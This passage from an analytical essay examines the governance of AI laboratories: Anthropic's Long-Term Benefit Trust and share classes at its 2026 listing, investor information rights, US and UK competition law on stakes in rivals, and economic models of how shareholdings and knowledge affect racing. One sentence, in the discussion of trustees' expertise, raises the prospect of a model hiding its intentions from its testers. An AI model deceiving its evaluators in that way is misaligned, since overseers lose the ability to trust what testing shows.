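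The vacancy left the Trust without a majority on the board. The Trust had gained its seats gradually, and it reached four only when it appointed Narasimhan on 14 April 2026. In May Jay Kreps, the first director it had elected, resigned. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops points out that the chief executive could normally break a tie. The seat was still empty in early October, though the trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling it. In the first six months after the Trust was supposed to have its majority, its directors outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most.

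The trustees have less power between elections. They advise the company's leaders, and Anthropic has to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or letting a majority of its shares change hands. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a new model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or persuade the other trustees to replace those directors, which could take too long to prevent the release.

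Anthropic also left a way to overrule the Trust. When it announced the arrangement, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A company might reasonably want this, since the trustees answer to nobody else and could turn out to be foolish or corrupt. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 prospectus, the founders can now overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. The employees vote through a special class of shares that carries no claim on profits.

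In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff threatened to leave and so defeated a board that had full legal authority. At Anthropic, the same alliance would have a legal way to prevail. The Trust therefore looks like a better defence against outside investors than against the founders. If the founders and most of the staff decided they had to race, the trustees could slow them down and make the disagreement visible, but probably could not stop them for long.

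This could still be useful, because a fight with the trustees would alert regulators, journalists and employees, some of whom joined because of the company's concern for safety. The balance of power will also shift when the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone.

### Objections to the Trust

For three years the most common complaint was that Anthropic had described the Trust in general terms but had not published the agreement that governs it. Writing on 7 October 2026, loops could not rule out that another unpublished contract obliged the Trust to choose directors in a particular way. Two weeks later a Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), complained that the Trust could fill the board and block important decisions while working under undisclosed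 rules.

Anthropic answered much of this on 26 October, when it attached the trust agreement to its application for a stock market listing. It could have published the agreement in 2023. During those three years, anyone who joined Anthropic or defended it because of the Trust had to take the Trust's strength largely on faith.

A second complaint concerns the trustees' backgrounds. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic says in the prospectus for its listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees serving in October had made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had once advised Open Philanthropy, was among the first trustees but left in 2024.

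Safety expertise matters because the trustees' main job is to judge directors, and through them the company's decisions about powerful models. Bernanke would be a good person to ask about mass unemployment, but is less obviously the right person to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions from its testers. The trustees can take advice, but much of the best advice on Anthropic's models will come from Anthropic's own staff, whose work the trustees are supposed to check.

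The trustees' independence has also come into question. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who might later want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce this problem with few drawbacks.

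Anthropic replies that the trustees are a genuine check because they hold none of its shares and are independent of its managers and investors. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees bring expertise from many fields, and Daniela Amodei argued that his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. This is a fair defence if the Trust is meant to oversee all of AI's effects on society. But Tallinn's main fear is that people will lose control of AI altogether, and trustees with such varied expertise may give that risk less attention than he would want.

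Anthropic has also published a *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year. The report measures the company's progress towards five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary by the Trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree in public. They would have more freedom to do so if they published their own report when they chose.

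Ordinary investors have the opposite worry. Kahn reports that critics think the Trust and the founders' special voting rights leave public shareholders little say over the company's direction. For someone who fears that investors will push a laboratory to race, limiting their influence is the purpose of the arrangement, but it does not restrain founders who want to race for their own reasons.

### Tallinn's account of his own influence

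Tallinn has spoken openly about how little his investments let him change. His first disappointment was that Anthropic did not sign the open letter of March 2023, though Elon Musk did. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions, and Anthropic said in a statement that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. In April 2023, Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed".

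Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that the letter asked for only six months partly to make it plain that no pause would happen without government intervention, so he could hardly have expected Anthropic to stop work because of it. He was disappointed by the company's public silence, since signing would have caused it little trouble beyond some awkwardness with customers and investors. If an early backer couldn't get a signature, he was unlikely to get a larger concession.

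He still thought Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing this work. An investor can be pleased with the company he chose and still conclude that choosing it didn't solve the problem.

By 2026 Tallinn had even less influence. In April Anthropic announced that it would withhold its strongest model, Claude Mythos, from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Tallinn regarded this as the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not regulate themselves. When Hsu asked later that month whether he had helped bring about the decision, he answered "not directly" and said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice". He added that he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

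Tallinn may be too modest. He has good relationships with the people who run the leading laboratories, and an argument he made to Amodei years ago could have affected the decision about Mythos without either man remembering it. But he didn't claim any credit for the decision, though he had good reason to, since critics often ask him why he invests in a technology he fears.

The Trust probably didn't force the decision either. Anthropic announced the delay a week before Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust its fourth director. The trustees may have advised on it, but they have not publicly described any such advice. Most likely, the company's leaders thought the model was dangerous and were willing to lose some revenue.

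The case for Tallinn's investment then rests more on his choice of founders than on anything he did afterwards. He backed people who, five years later, held back a valuable product. But if the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, as his own account of 2021 suggests, they would probably have been running Anthropic in 2026 without him, with the same worries about Mythos. In that case he didn't create a competitor, but he also loses most of the credit for its good behaviour. He could claim some credit if investors who cared only about profit would have changed or replaced the founders, but by 2026 Anthropic had plenty of ordinary investors and the founders were still in charge.

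### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after an offering priced at $83 a share. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. By then, Mowshowitz and others had spent several weeks reading the prospectus, which describes five kinds of shares, of which only Class A was offered to the public.

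| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
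| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The table shows why shareholders can no longer outvote the founders. Even if every Class A shareholder voted against them, the founders' single Class F share would decide the vote. According to the prospectus, buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' majority, and selling or giving away their own shares barely affects it. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

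The founders' control through Class F has limits. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that owns it. Before the listing, investors could elect one director, Razavi. Now no group of investors can fill a seat without the founders' support.

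Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The Trust is much more unusual, because at most companies with such shares the founders also choose the majority of the board.

Anthropic's founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Together they own about a tenth of the company. The early investors who were worried about AI own less, but how much less is hard to say. An American prospectus has to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, but it can omit a smaller investor who isn't a director, an executive or a seller in the offering. Hsu suggested that Tallinn's stake was worth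 $10 billion, which would have been less than 1% of the company at the offer price, but he got the figure by asking an AI and warned that it could be totally wrong.

Charities that own Anthropic shares don't necessarily control the votes either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two contracts accompanying the prospectus that irrevocably give Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the votes of charitable shareholders. An early investor's gift of shares to such a charity may fund a lot of good, but it also gives Amodei more votes. The company itself has put about 5% of its shares into a fund for donations, and those shares have no votes.

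Rijo also found a rule that takes Class E shares away from anyone who joins a competitor. The company would understandably not want a competitor's staff voting on its rules, but this also means that employees who leave for another laboratory in protest cannot take part in any later vote on the Trust.

The listing makes a private stake much less necessary for an investor who only wants to watch Anthropic. Anyone can now read the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, and the investors' rights agreement, which sets out what Anthropic's private backers were entitled to. The accounts are also public, and the company must update them every quarter. The prospectus also shows how much computing power Anthropic intends to pay for, which is one of the best clues to how fast a laboratory plans to move. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that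 Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. In 2021 an outsider would have needed information rights, or a founder willing to talk, to learn anything comparable.

Anthropic blacked out some of the most useful details in its commercial contracts, including the price of its chips and the revenue targets it must meet to get some of Google's money. These targets would show how strongly its financing pushes it to sell more. Securities law also mainly covers what affects the share price, and it doesn't require a company to publish every worrying test result from an unfinished model. Tallinn or Musk would have most wanted a stake to bring them that kind of news.

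The prospectus openly describes the plan that worries Tallinn most. He told Hsu that companies were under economic pressure to use each generation of AI to build the next, until humans had no part in the process. Mowshowitz writes that doing this is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't. He also thinks the company plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has reason to sound normal, but it also risks lawsuits if it leaves out a serious risk, and the filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

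## What an investor may learn about a rival: contracts and competition law

Google is one of Anthropic's main competitors, with Gemini competing against Claude. It also knows the revenue targets that Anthropic blacked out of its public prospectus, because they are in Google's own contract with Anthropic. An early backer like Tallinn may not be able to see them. Contracts and competition law both limit what a company can learn from a stake in a rival, but they leave large gaps.

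### Information rights in practice

Many American start-ups adapt model contracts from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors in young companies. Under the model terms, the company may withhold trade secrets even from investors with information rights, and it need not give any information to an investor that is a competitor. It can also withhold sensitive documents from a board observer.

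Much then depends on who counts as a competitor. The model definition usually excludes an investment firm that owns only a small part of a competing company and can't appoint its directors. Tallinn's fund could probably hold small stakes in several laboratories without counting as a competitor, unless one of them had insisted on stricter terms. Musk would count as one because he runs xAI.

The confidentiality clause is a bigger obstacle for someone who invests in order to raise the alarm. Investors typically promise to keep what they learn secret and to use it only to monitor their investment. An investor who found a frightening test result in a board paper could take it to the founders or the directors, but giving it to a newspaper would probably break the contract. American rules protect anyone who reports a possible securities offence to the stock market regulator, but building a dangerous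 model is not necessarily a securities offence.

Most of what investors receive is more routine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI told some of its investors in a note that it had been adding computing capacity faster than Anthropic. Someone worried about racing between AI developers could learn a little from such a note, but companies write these notes to reassure investors, and Bloomberg reported on this one within the week.

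When a competitor bids for a whole company, the two sides often let only a "clean team" of outside lawyers and accountants read the most sensitive documents. OpenAI could have proposed this to xAI and its partners in February 2025 if it had wanted to consider their offer.

### OpenAI's warning to its investors

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and asked the investors not to back five competitors. *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) lists them as Anthropic, xAI, Sutskever's new laboratory Safe Superintelligence, and the AI search companies Perplexity and Glean. It reports that the request was not legally binding and did not apply to existing investments. Three sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI expected an exclusive arrangement, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back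 Rival Startups*.

Altman gave a different account under oath. He denied that anyone had to forgo backing competitors to invest in OpenAI. But he said that some investors would receive ongoing access to confidential information, and that OpenAI told them it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a ruling by Gonzalez Rogers in Musk's lawsuit, quotes his statement.

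OpenAI argued that experienced investors are more useful to a company if they can see its sensitive plans, but could misuse those plans if they were also closely involved with a competitor. It had already had trouble of this kind in 2022, when Reid Hoffman, then an OpenAI director, co-founded a competing laboratory called Inflection. The website techyes publishes messages from October 2022 in which Sutskever wrote that he "felt betrayed", and reports that OpenAI's leaders were already considering a ban on investors backing competing laboratories.

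Musk and xAI called the policy an illegal boycott. An AI laboratory needs billions of dollars for computers, and few investors can supply that much. If the most sought-after company makes them choose, its competitors may not raise enough money. According to the Financial Times text on OODAloop, venture capital firms rarely face demands for exclusivity, and Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had backed both OpenAI and xAI. Clark, in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, points out that investors once normally avoided funding direct competitors but increasingly fund them to hedge their bets. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares this to buying an index fund.

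Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the policy in March 2025. She gave the newspaper reports little weight, and xAI could not produce a sworn statement from any investor. Its finance chief said that one investor had turned xAI down because of OpenAI's policy, but xAI submitted this evidence late and she disregarded it. She also noted that xAI had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. She did not decide whether OpenAI had pressured anyone.

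The fear that rivals would be unable to raise money looks exaggerated for the big laboratories. Anthropic was on the list, and it has since raised many times as much as OpenAI did in that round. It would be harder to notice if a small laboratory lost its only willing lead investor.

On Altman's account, a fund could presumably hold a small stake in every laboratory, remain passive and keep its access to OpenAI's information. It would risk losing that access if it took a board seat at a second laboratory. The policy therefore discourages investors from having a voice in several companies, which is Tallinn's stated reason for investing.

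### One person on two boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, and nobody has to prove that the overlap did harm. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) explains that the rule is meant to remove the opportunity for competitors to coordinate or exchange sensitive information. Someone whose two companies become competitors after his election generally has a year to leave one of them.

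The rule has exceptions that matter for AI. In early 2025 it covered only corporations with more than about $48.6 million in capital and accumulated profits. It did not apply if either company's competing sales were below about $4.9 million, or below 2% of that company's total sales. DeepMind in 2013 and OpenAI in 2017 sold almost nothing, so one person could probably have been a director of two such laboratories without breaking this rule, and could have followed much of the field from those positions.

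The 2% exception also helps very large companies. Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI from March 2018 to March 2023. Microsoft's total sales were about $198 billion in the year to June 2022, so it could have sold almost $4 billion of products that competed with OpenAI's before the ban applied. Hoffman left OpenAI's board to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Zilis, who worked for Musk, left the same month.

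After Altman returned in November 2023, Microsoft got an observer seat on OpenAI's board and assigned it to an executive, Deannah Templeton. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later told the court in Musk's case that an observer can count as a director under Section 8, and that a company can't avoid the ban by sending an agent to sit on a competitor's board. On this reading, Musk could hardly send an employee to observe OpenAI's board while he runs xAI.

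Two Republican members of the FTC supported the filing and objected only to a separate argument about unfair competition, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Ferguson became the agency's chairman that month, so its view of Section 8 seemed likely to survive the change of government. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* was still warning companies to expect closer scrutiny.

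But the rule did little to help Musk. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about Hoffman's and Templeton's roles (Fortune, 2025). A month later she ruled that Musk's side could not bring the claim, because Hoffman and Templeton had left OpenAI's board before it was filed. Companies can apparently avoid this kind of private lawsuit by ending an overlap before a claim is filed, although the person who leaves keeps any information they learned.

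Microsoft did not have to rely on what Templeton remembered. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the three largest such partnerships, notes that Microsoft was to keep receiving information from OpenAI after giving up its observer seat.

### Shares held "solely for investment"

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American rule on mergers, forbids buying all or part of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, so it can apply to a minority stake. It exempts people who buy shares "solely for investment" and do not use them, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition.

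A related law requires buyers to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares (above $126.4 million in 2025). A buyer who will hold no more than 10% is exempt if the shares are "solely for the purpose of investment", meaning that the buyer does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. A buyer who proposes a director or competes with the company can lose the exemption. In 2016 the investment fund ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a claim that it had relied on the exemption while planning to influence two oil service companies that wanted to merge.

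Musk's $5 million stake in DeepMind was far too small to need notification. Today's stakes can be much larger, and investors who are concerned about AI have unusual trouble with both exemptions because they tend to say publicly that they want influence, as Tallinn has on a podcast. His statement would not make his shares illegal, since a court would still ask whether he could reduce competition, but it would make it harder for him to claim he was only investing.

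A lawsuit about coal suggests how a court might treat an investor who owned parts of several AI laboratories and pressed them all to slow down. In 2024 Texas and other states sued three of the largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used shares in competing coal companies to press for lower output as part of a campaign on climate change. The managers replied that they held the shares solely for investment, but in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. A court might see the AI investor's pressure as a similar attempt to restrict supply, even if he believed he was preventing a catastrophe.

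### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft could see

The notification rule generally doesn't apply to non-voting shares, which is one reason for a large company to accept them. Google and Amazon both took non-voting shares in Anthropic. They also secured other rights by contract, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

| Investor and laboratory | Invested by January 2025 | Formal rights | Finding of the UK regulator |
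|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.75 billion | Board observer until July 2024 | Influence, but not control |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion | No votes; may advise managers; early notice of a possible takeover | None, because Anthropic did too little business in the UK |
| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion | No votes or board seat; may advise managers | Too little influence to count as a merger |

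The amounts come from the FTC report. FTC staff studied documents that the five companies had supplied up to September 2024. The report usually conceals which company a finding refers to, so it is hard to say what Google could see, but the general pattern is clear enough.

At least one of the cloud companies could see its partner's customer numbers and week-to-week changes in revenue. At least one received advance notice of important decisions. One laboratory could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud, so the partner presumably knew about new models before the public did. By contrast, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

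The technical information was even more valuable. Several partnerships gave the investor access to some of the laboratory's core technology, which can include its models and training methods. One company called the exchange of employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the investor's own model could compete. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people and computers to continue the work.

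No investor concerned about AI is known to have had access like this, and Tallinn could not have obtained it by buying more shares. Google, Amazon and Microsoft got it mainly because they supplied the computers, and a laboratory must tell its supplier what it plans to build. One company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure.

The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, notes that Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of it. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies in May 2026, but it was concerned with Altman's personal investments, not with what Microsoft could see.

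### The British test of influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships to decide whether they counted as mergers. To count, a partnership must give the investor at least "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without controlling it. The target must also have UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together must have at least a quarter of some UK market.

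The CMA cleared Amazon's investment in Anthropic first, in September 2024, because Anthropic's British business was too small. It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence, but it thought rights to advise on important business could contribute to such influence (Competition Intelligence, 2024). Amazon had the right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, whereas Musk had no such right at DeepMind.

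Google had similar rights to advise Anthropic's managers under a side letter whose first version dated from October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) says that the regulator learned of these rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon. The CMA concluded that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic, noting that other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things, that Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, and that nothing in the companies' internal documents suggested Anthropic was deferring to Google.

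The CMA found a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, most of it technical and related to carrying out their computing and distribution agreements. This was a good reason to doubt that Google was steering Anthropic. But an investor who wanted to know how capable the next model would be might learn more from technical contact than from a shareholder vote. The British test is about influence, so a company can learn a great deal about a competitor and still pass it.

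Microsoft had more influence. MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025) reports that the CMA found a "high degree" of material influence, but not control of OpenAI's commercial policy. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA thought Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so it had to decide whether that influence had since become control. In March 2025 it decided that it had not. Microsoft avoided a merger review partly because it had gained its influence years earlier. The CMA added that its decision was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise", according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

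### Do investors take start-ups' secrets?

Research on other industries suggests that founders worry a lot about investors copying their inventions. In a 2009 study, Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver examined which of 1,646 start-ups that raised money in the 1990s took it from the investment arms of large companies. When the start-up and the large company were in the same industry, such deals were more likely if patents protected inventions well in that industry and less likely if they protected them poorly. A company will not pay for an invention it can't inspect, and a founder without a good patent is afraid to show it to a company that could copy it. The study measured how often investments happened, so it is evidence of what founders feared, not of how often anyone stole their ideas.

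AI laboratories keep many of their methods secret to protect them. On this evidence, they should be wary of taking money from Google or Microsoft, but they took it anyway, probably because they needed computers. A 2008 study of technology start-ups by Riitta Katila and colleagues found that founders accept the risk of having a large company as an investor when they need resources that it is especially able to provide.

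An investor can also spread secrets without having a competing business. Emily Cox Pahnke and colleagues (2015) tracked start-ups making devices for minimally invasive surgery across a 22-year period. Those that shared a venture capital investor with a competitor tended to introduce fewer new products, which the researchers attributed to information leaking through the investor. Other differences between the start-ups may explain part of this. Still, the finding gives laboratories a reason to be careful with an investor like Tallinn, who has invested in several of them, even if they trust his motives.

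### When the safety-minded investor is a competitor

Suppose a laboratory fears that a competitor is about to release a dangerous model, and buys 5% of the competitor to find out. The usual contract would probably give the laboratory no information rights, because it is a competitor. Section 8 would bar its executives from the other company's board once both companies had substantial sales. If the laboratory tried to delay the release, it could no longer claim to hold the shares solely for investment, and a regulator might suspect that it only wanted to keep a better product off the market.

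That suspicion would often be right. Musk says he fears what OpenAI might build, but he also runs a company that would gain if OpenAI slowed down, and neither a judge nor OpenAI can easily tell which motive he is acting on. A competitor that saw alarming progress might also speed up its own work.

But the rules also shut out some of the people best able to recognise a danger. A researcher at a competing laboratory can often judge a worrying test result better than a wealthy outsider, and may know how to fix the problem. Yet the outsider is more likely to get a board seat or an observer's place.

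Laboratories could let independent testers or a government institute see the results and pass on a warning without revealing prices or training methods, much as a clean team does in a takeover. This would help, but a model's danger is hard to separate from its commercial value. Anthropic held back Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and a competitor that learned how dangerous it was would also have learned how far ahead Anthropic was.

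## How a financial interest in a rival changes the incentive to race

Contracts and competition law limit what the owner of one AI laboratory can learn or do through a stake in another. But even without information or votes, a stake can weaken the owner's incentive to race, because the owner earns money when the other laboratory does well. Economists have studied this effect since the 1980s, mostly because they worried that companies with shares in each other would compete too little. People who think AI laboratories compete too hard might welcome the effect, if it is large enough.

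### Passive stakes and controlling stakes

Suppose the owner of company A buys a share s of a rival, B, but gets no say in B's decisions. He now wants to maximize A's profit plus s times B's profit, rather than A's profit alone. If s is 20% and A wins a contract that would have earned B $10 million, his share of B's profit is $2 million smaller. He may still want A to win the contract, but he gains less from it than he would without the B shares.

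Reynolds and Snapp (1986), in *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures*, worked out that when companies in the same market hold partial stakes in one another, each produces a little less than it otherwise would, because some of the customers it gives up go to companies whose profits it shares. Prices rise even though no company controls another and none has agreed to raise them.

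The owner's share of his own company matters too. If he owns half of A, he gets 50 cents of each dollar it earns, so a 20% share of B affects his incentives as much as a 40% share would if he owned all of A. An investor like Tallinn, with small stakes in several laboratories, may have little financial reason to care which of them wins, but he can't make decisions for any of them.

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, Salop and O'Brien (2000) distinguish the right to a share of a firm's profits from the power to make its decisions. If firm A holds a passive stake in its rival B, A competes less hard but B's behaviour doesn't change. Control of B does change B's behaviour, and the change can be drastic if the controlling owner has only a small claim on B's profits. If an owner has all of A and 10% of B, and chooses B's managers, he gains from a decision that costs B 50 and earns A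 10, because he loses only 5 through B. If he owned all of B, he would lose the full 50 and would refuse. Partial ownership with control can therefore reduce competition more than a complete merger. In the extreme case, the owner keeps B's product off the market to protect A's.

Someone who wanted to slow AI down might like being able to hold back a competing laboratory without buying most of it. But their own laboratory would have no financial reason to slow down, except that its lead would be more comfortable.

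### How large a stake would have to be

An invented example, not taken from any published model, shows how large a passive stake must be to stop a laboratory from racing. Laboratories A and B each have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100. A can cut back on safety, which raises its chance to 60% but adds a 10% risk of a disaster that makes both laboratories worthless. A's owner holds all of A and a share s of B.

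If A stays careful, its owner can expect 50 from A and 50s from B, where s is his share of B. If A cuts back, there is a 90% chance that one of the two companies gets the prize, so he can expect 0.9 × (60 + 40s), which is 54 + 36s. Without a stake in B, he gains 4 by cutting back, while B's expected winnings fall by 14, from 50 to 36. He will stay careful only if his share of B's loss is larger than his gain, which requires more than 4/14 of B, or about 29%. A 1% stake reduces his gain only from 4 to 3.86, so he still benefits from cutting back.

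The answer depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks the shortcut is.

| Risk of disaster, in the owner's opinion | Share of B needed to stop him |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 17% or more | None |

An owner who puts the risk at 17% refuses the shortcut for purely selfish reasons. A 1% stake in a rival would change his decision only if he put the risk between about 16.4% and 16.7%. Persuading an owner that the risk is 17% rather than 1% would do more to discourage the shortcut than selling him most of a competitor.

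The example also leaves out what else the disaster would destroy. If the owner would lose something he values at more than 40, such as his other companies or his life, a 10% risk would deter him even without a stake in B. An owner who worries about AI presumably counts these losses already. If he cuts corners anyway, he probably believes that the risk is small or that a competitor will take it if he doesn't.

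B can take the same shortcut, and a stake held by A's owner doesn't restrain B. If both laboratories cut back and the two risks are independent, their chances are equal again, but there is only an 81% chance that anyone wins. Each company can then expect 40.5, instead of the 50 it could expect if both stayed careful. Once B has cut back, A's owner will stay careful only if he owns more than a third of B.

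The two owners could restrain each other by swapping shares. If each gave the other a little over a quarter of his company, neither would gain by cutting back on safety, whatever the other did. Competition authorities would certainly scrutinize a swap that large between two leading labs.

No investor who is concerned about AI and runs a laboratory is known to own close to 29% of a competitor, the stake needed in the example. The largest comparable stakes belong to technology companies. Google's 13.4% of Anthropic is less than half the required stake, and Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI is slightly below it.

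More elaborate models also suggest that competition for the prize causes much of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that three racing laboratories would get through the takeoff to very powerful AI in 18 months, compared with 69 months if a common rule bound all of them. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 75.0% when they race and 4.1% when they coordinate. Removing the advantage of arriving first closes more than 90% of that gap, while forcing every laboratory to spend 25% of its effort on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including one that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, so they are better evidence of what matters in a race than of how likely a catastrophe is.

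Complete profit-sharing would remove this contest, because every owner would earn the same whoever won. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) similarly finds that competition can make companies release AI too early even where maximising their joint profits would lead to the right date. However, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that consolidation helps only in some settings. All these results concern full coordination or mergers, so they lend little support to the idea that stakes of a few percent would reduce racing.

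### When knowing about a rival adds to the danger

Investors such as Musk wanted a stake in an AI developer so they could see what it was doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which more knowledge usually increases the danger.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

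In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They had hostility in mind, but the formula also fits a shareholding. If a team's owner cares only about money and holds a share s of the rival, the rival's success is worth s to him, so his enmity is 1 − s. A 1% stake lowers his enmity from 1 to 0.99.

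The easiest case to solve is one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning, and all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en). If that is above 1, the teams choose 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more relative to recklessness.

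The formulas for the other cases are longer. For two teams, they give these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. The difference between the last two columns matters more to an investor who wants to watch a rival. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its opponent is weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, a strong team also cuts corners if the other is close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. Knowing each other's capabilities therefore makes the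 race more dangerous in every row except the bottom one. In that row, skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile, so the knowledge makes the race safer.

If the owner of a laboratory takes a small stake in a competitor to keep an eye on it, the stake would offset very little of the risk added by the information. In the top row, letting both teams see each other raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If each owner also held 1% of the other's company, the risk would fall by about a third of a percentage point.

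An outside investor who keeps what he learns to himself does not change what the teams know, so this problem need not arise. But his silence is hard to guarantee. Musk told Larry Page about DeepMind while holding shares in it, and later started a competing laboratory.

### When it helps

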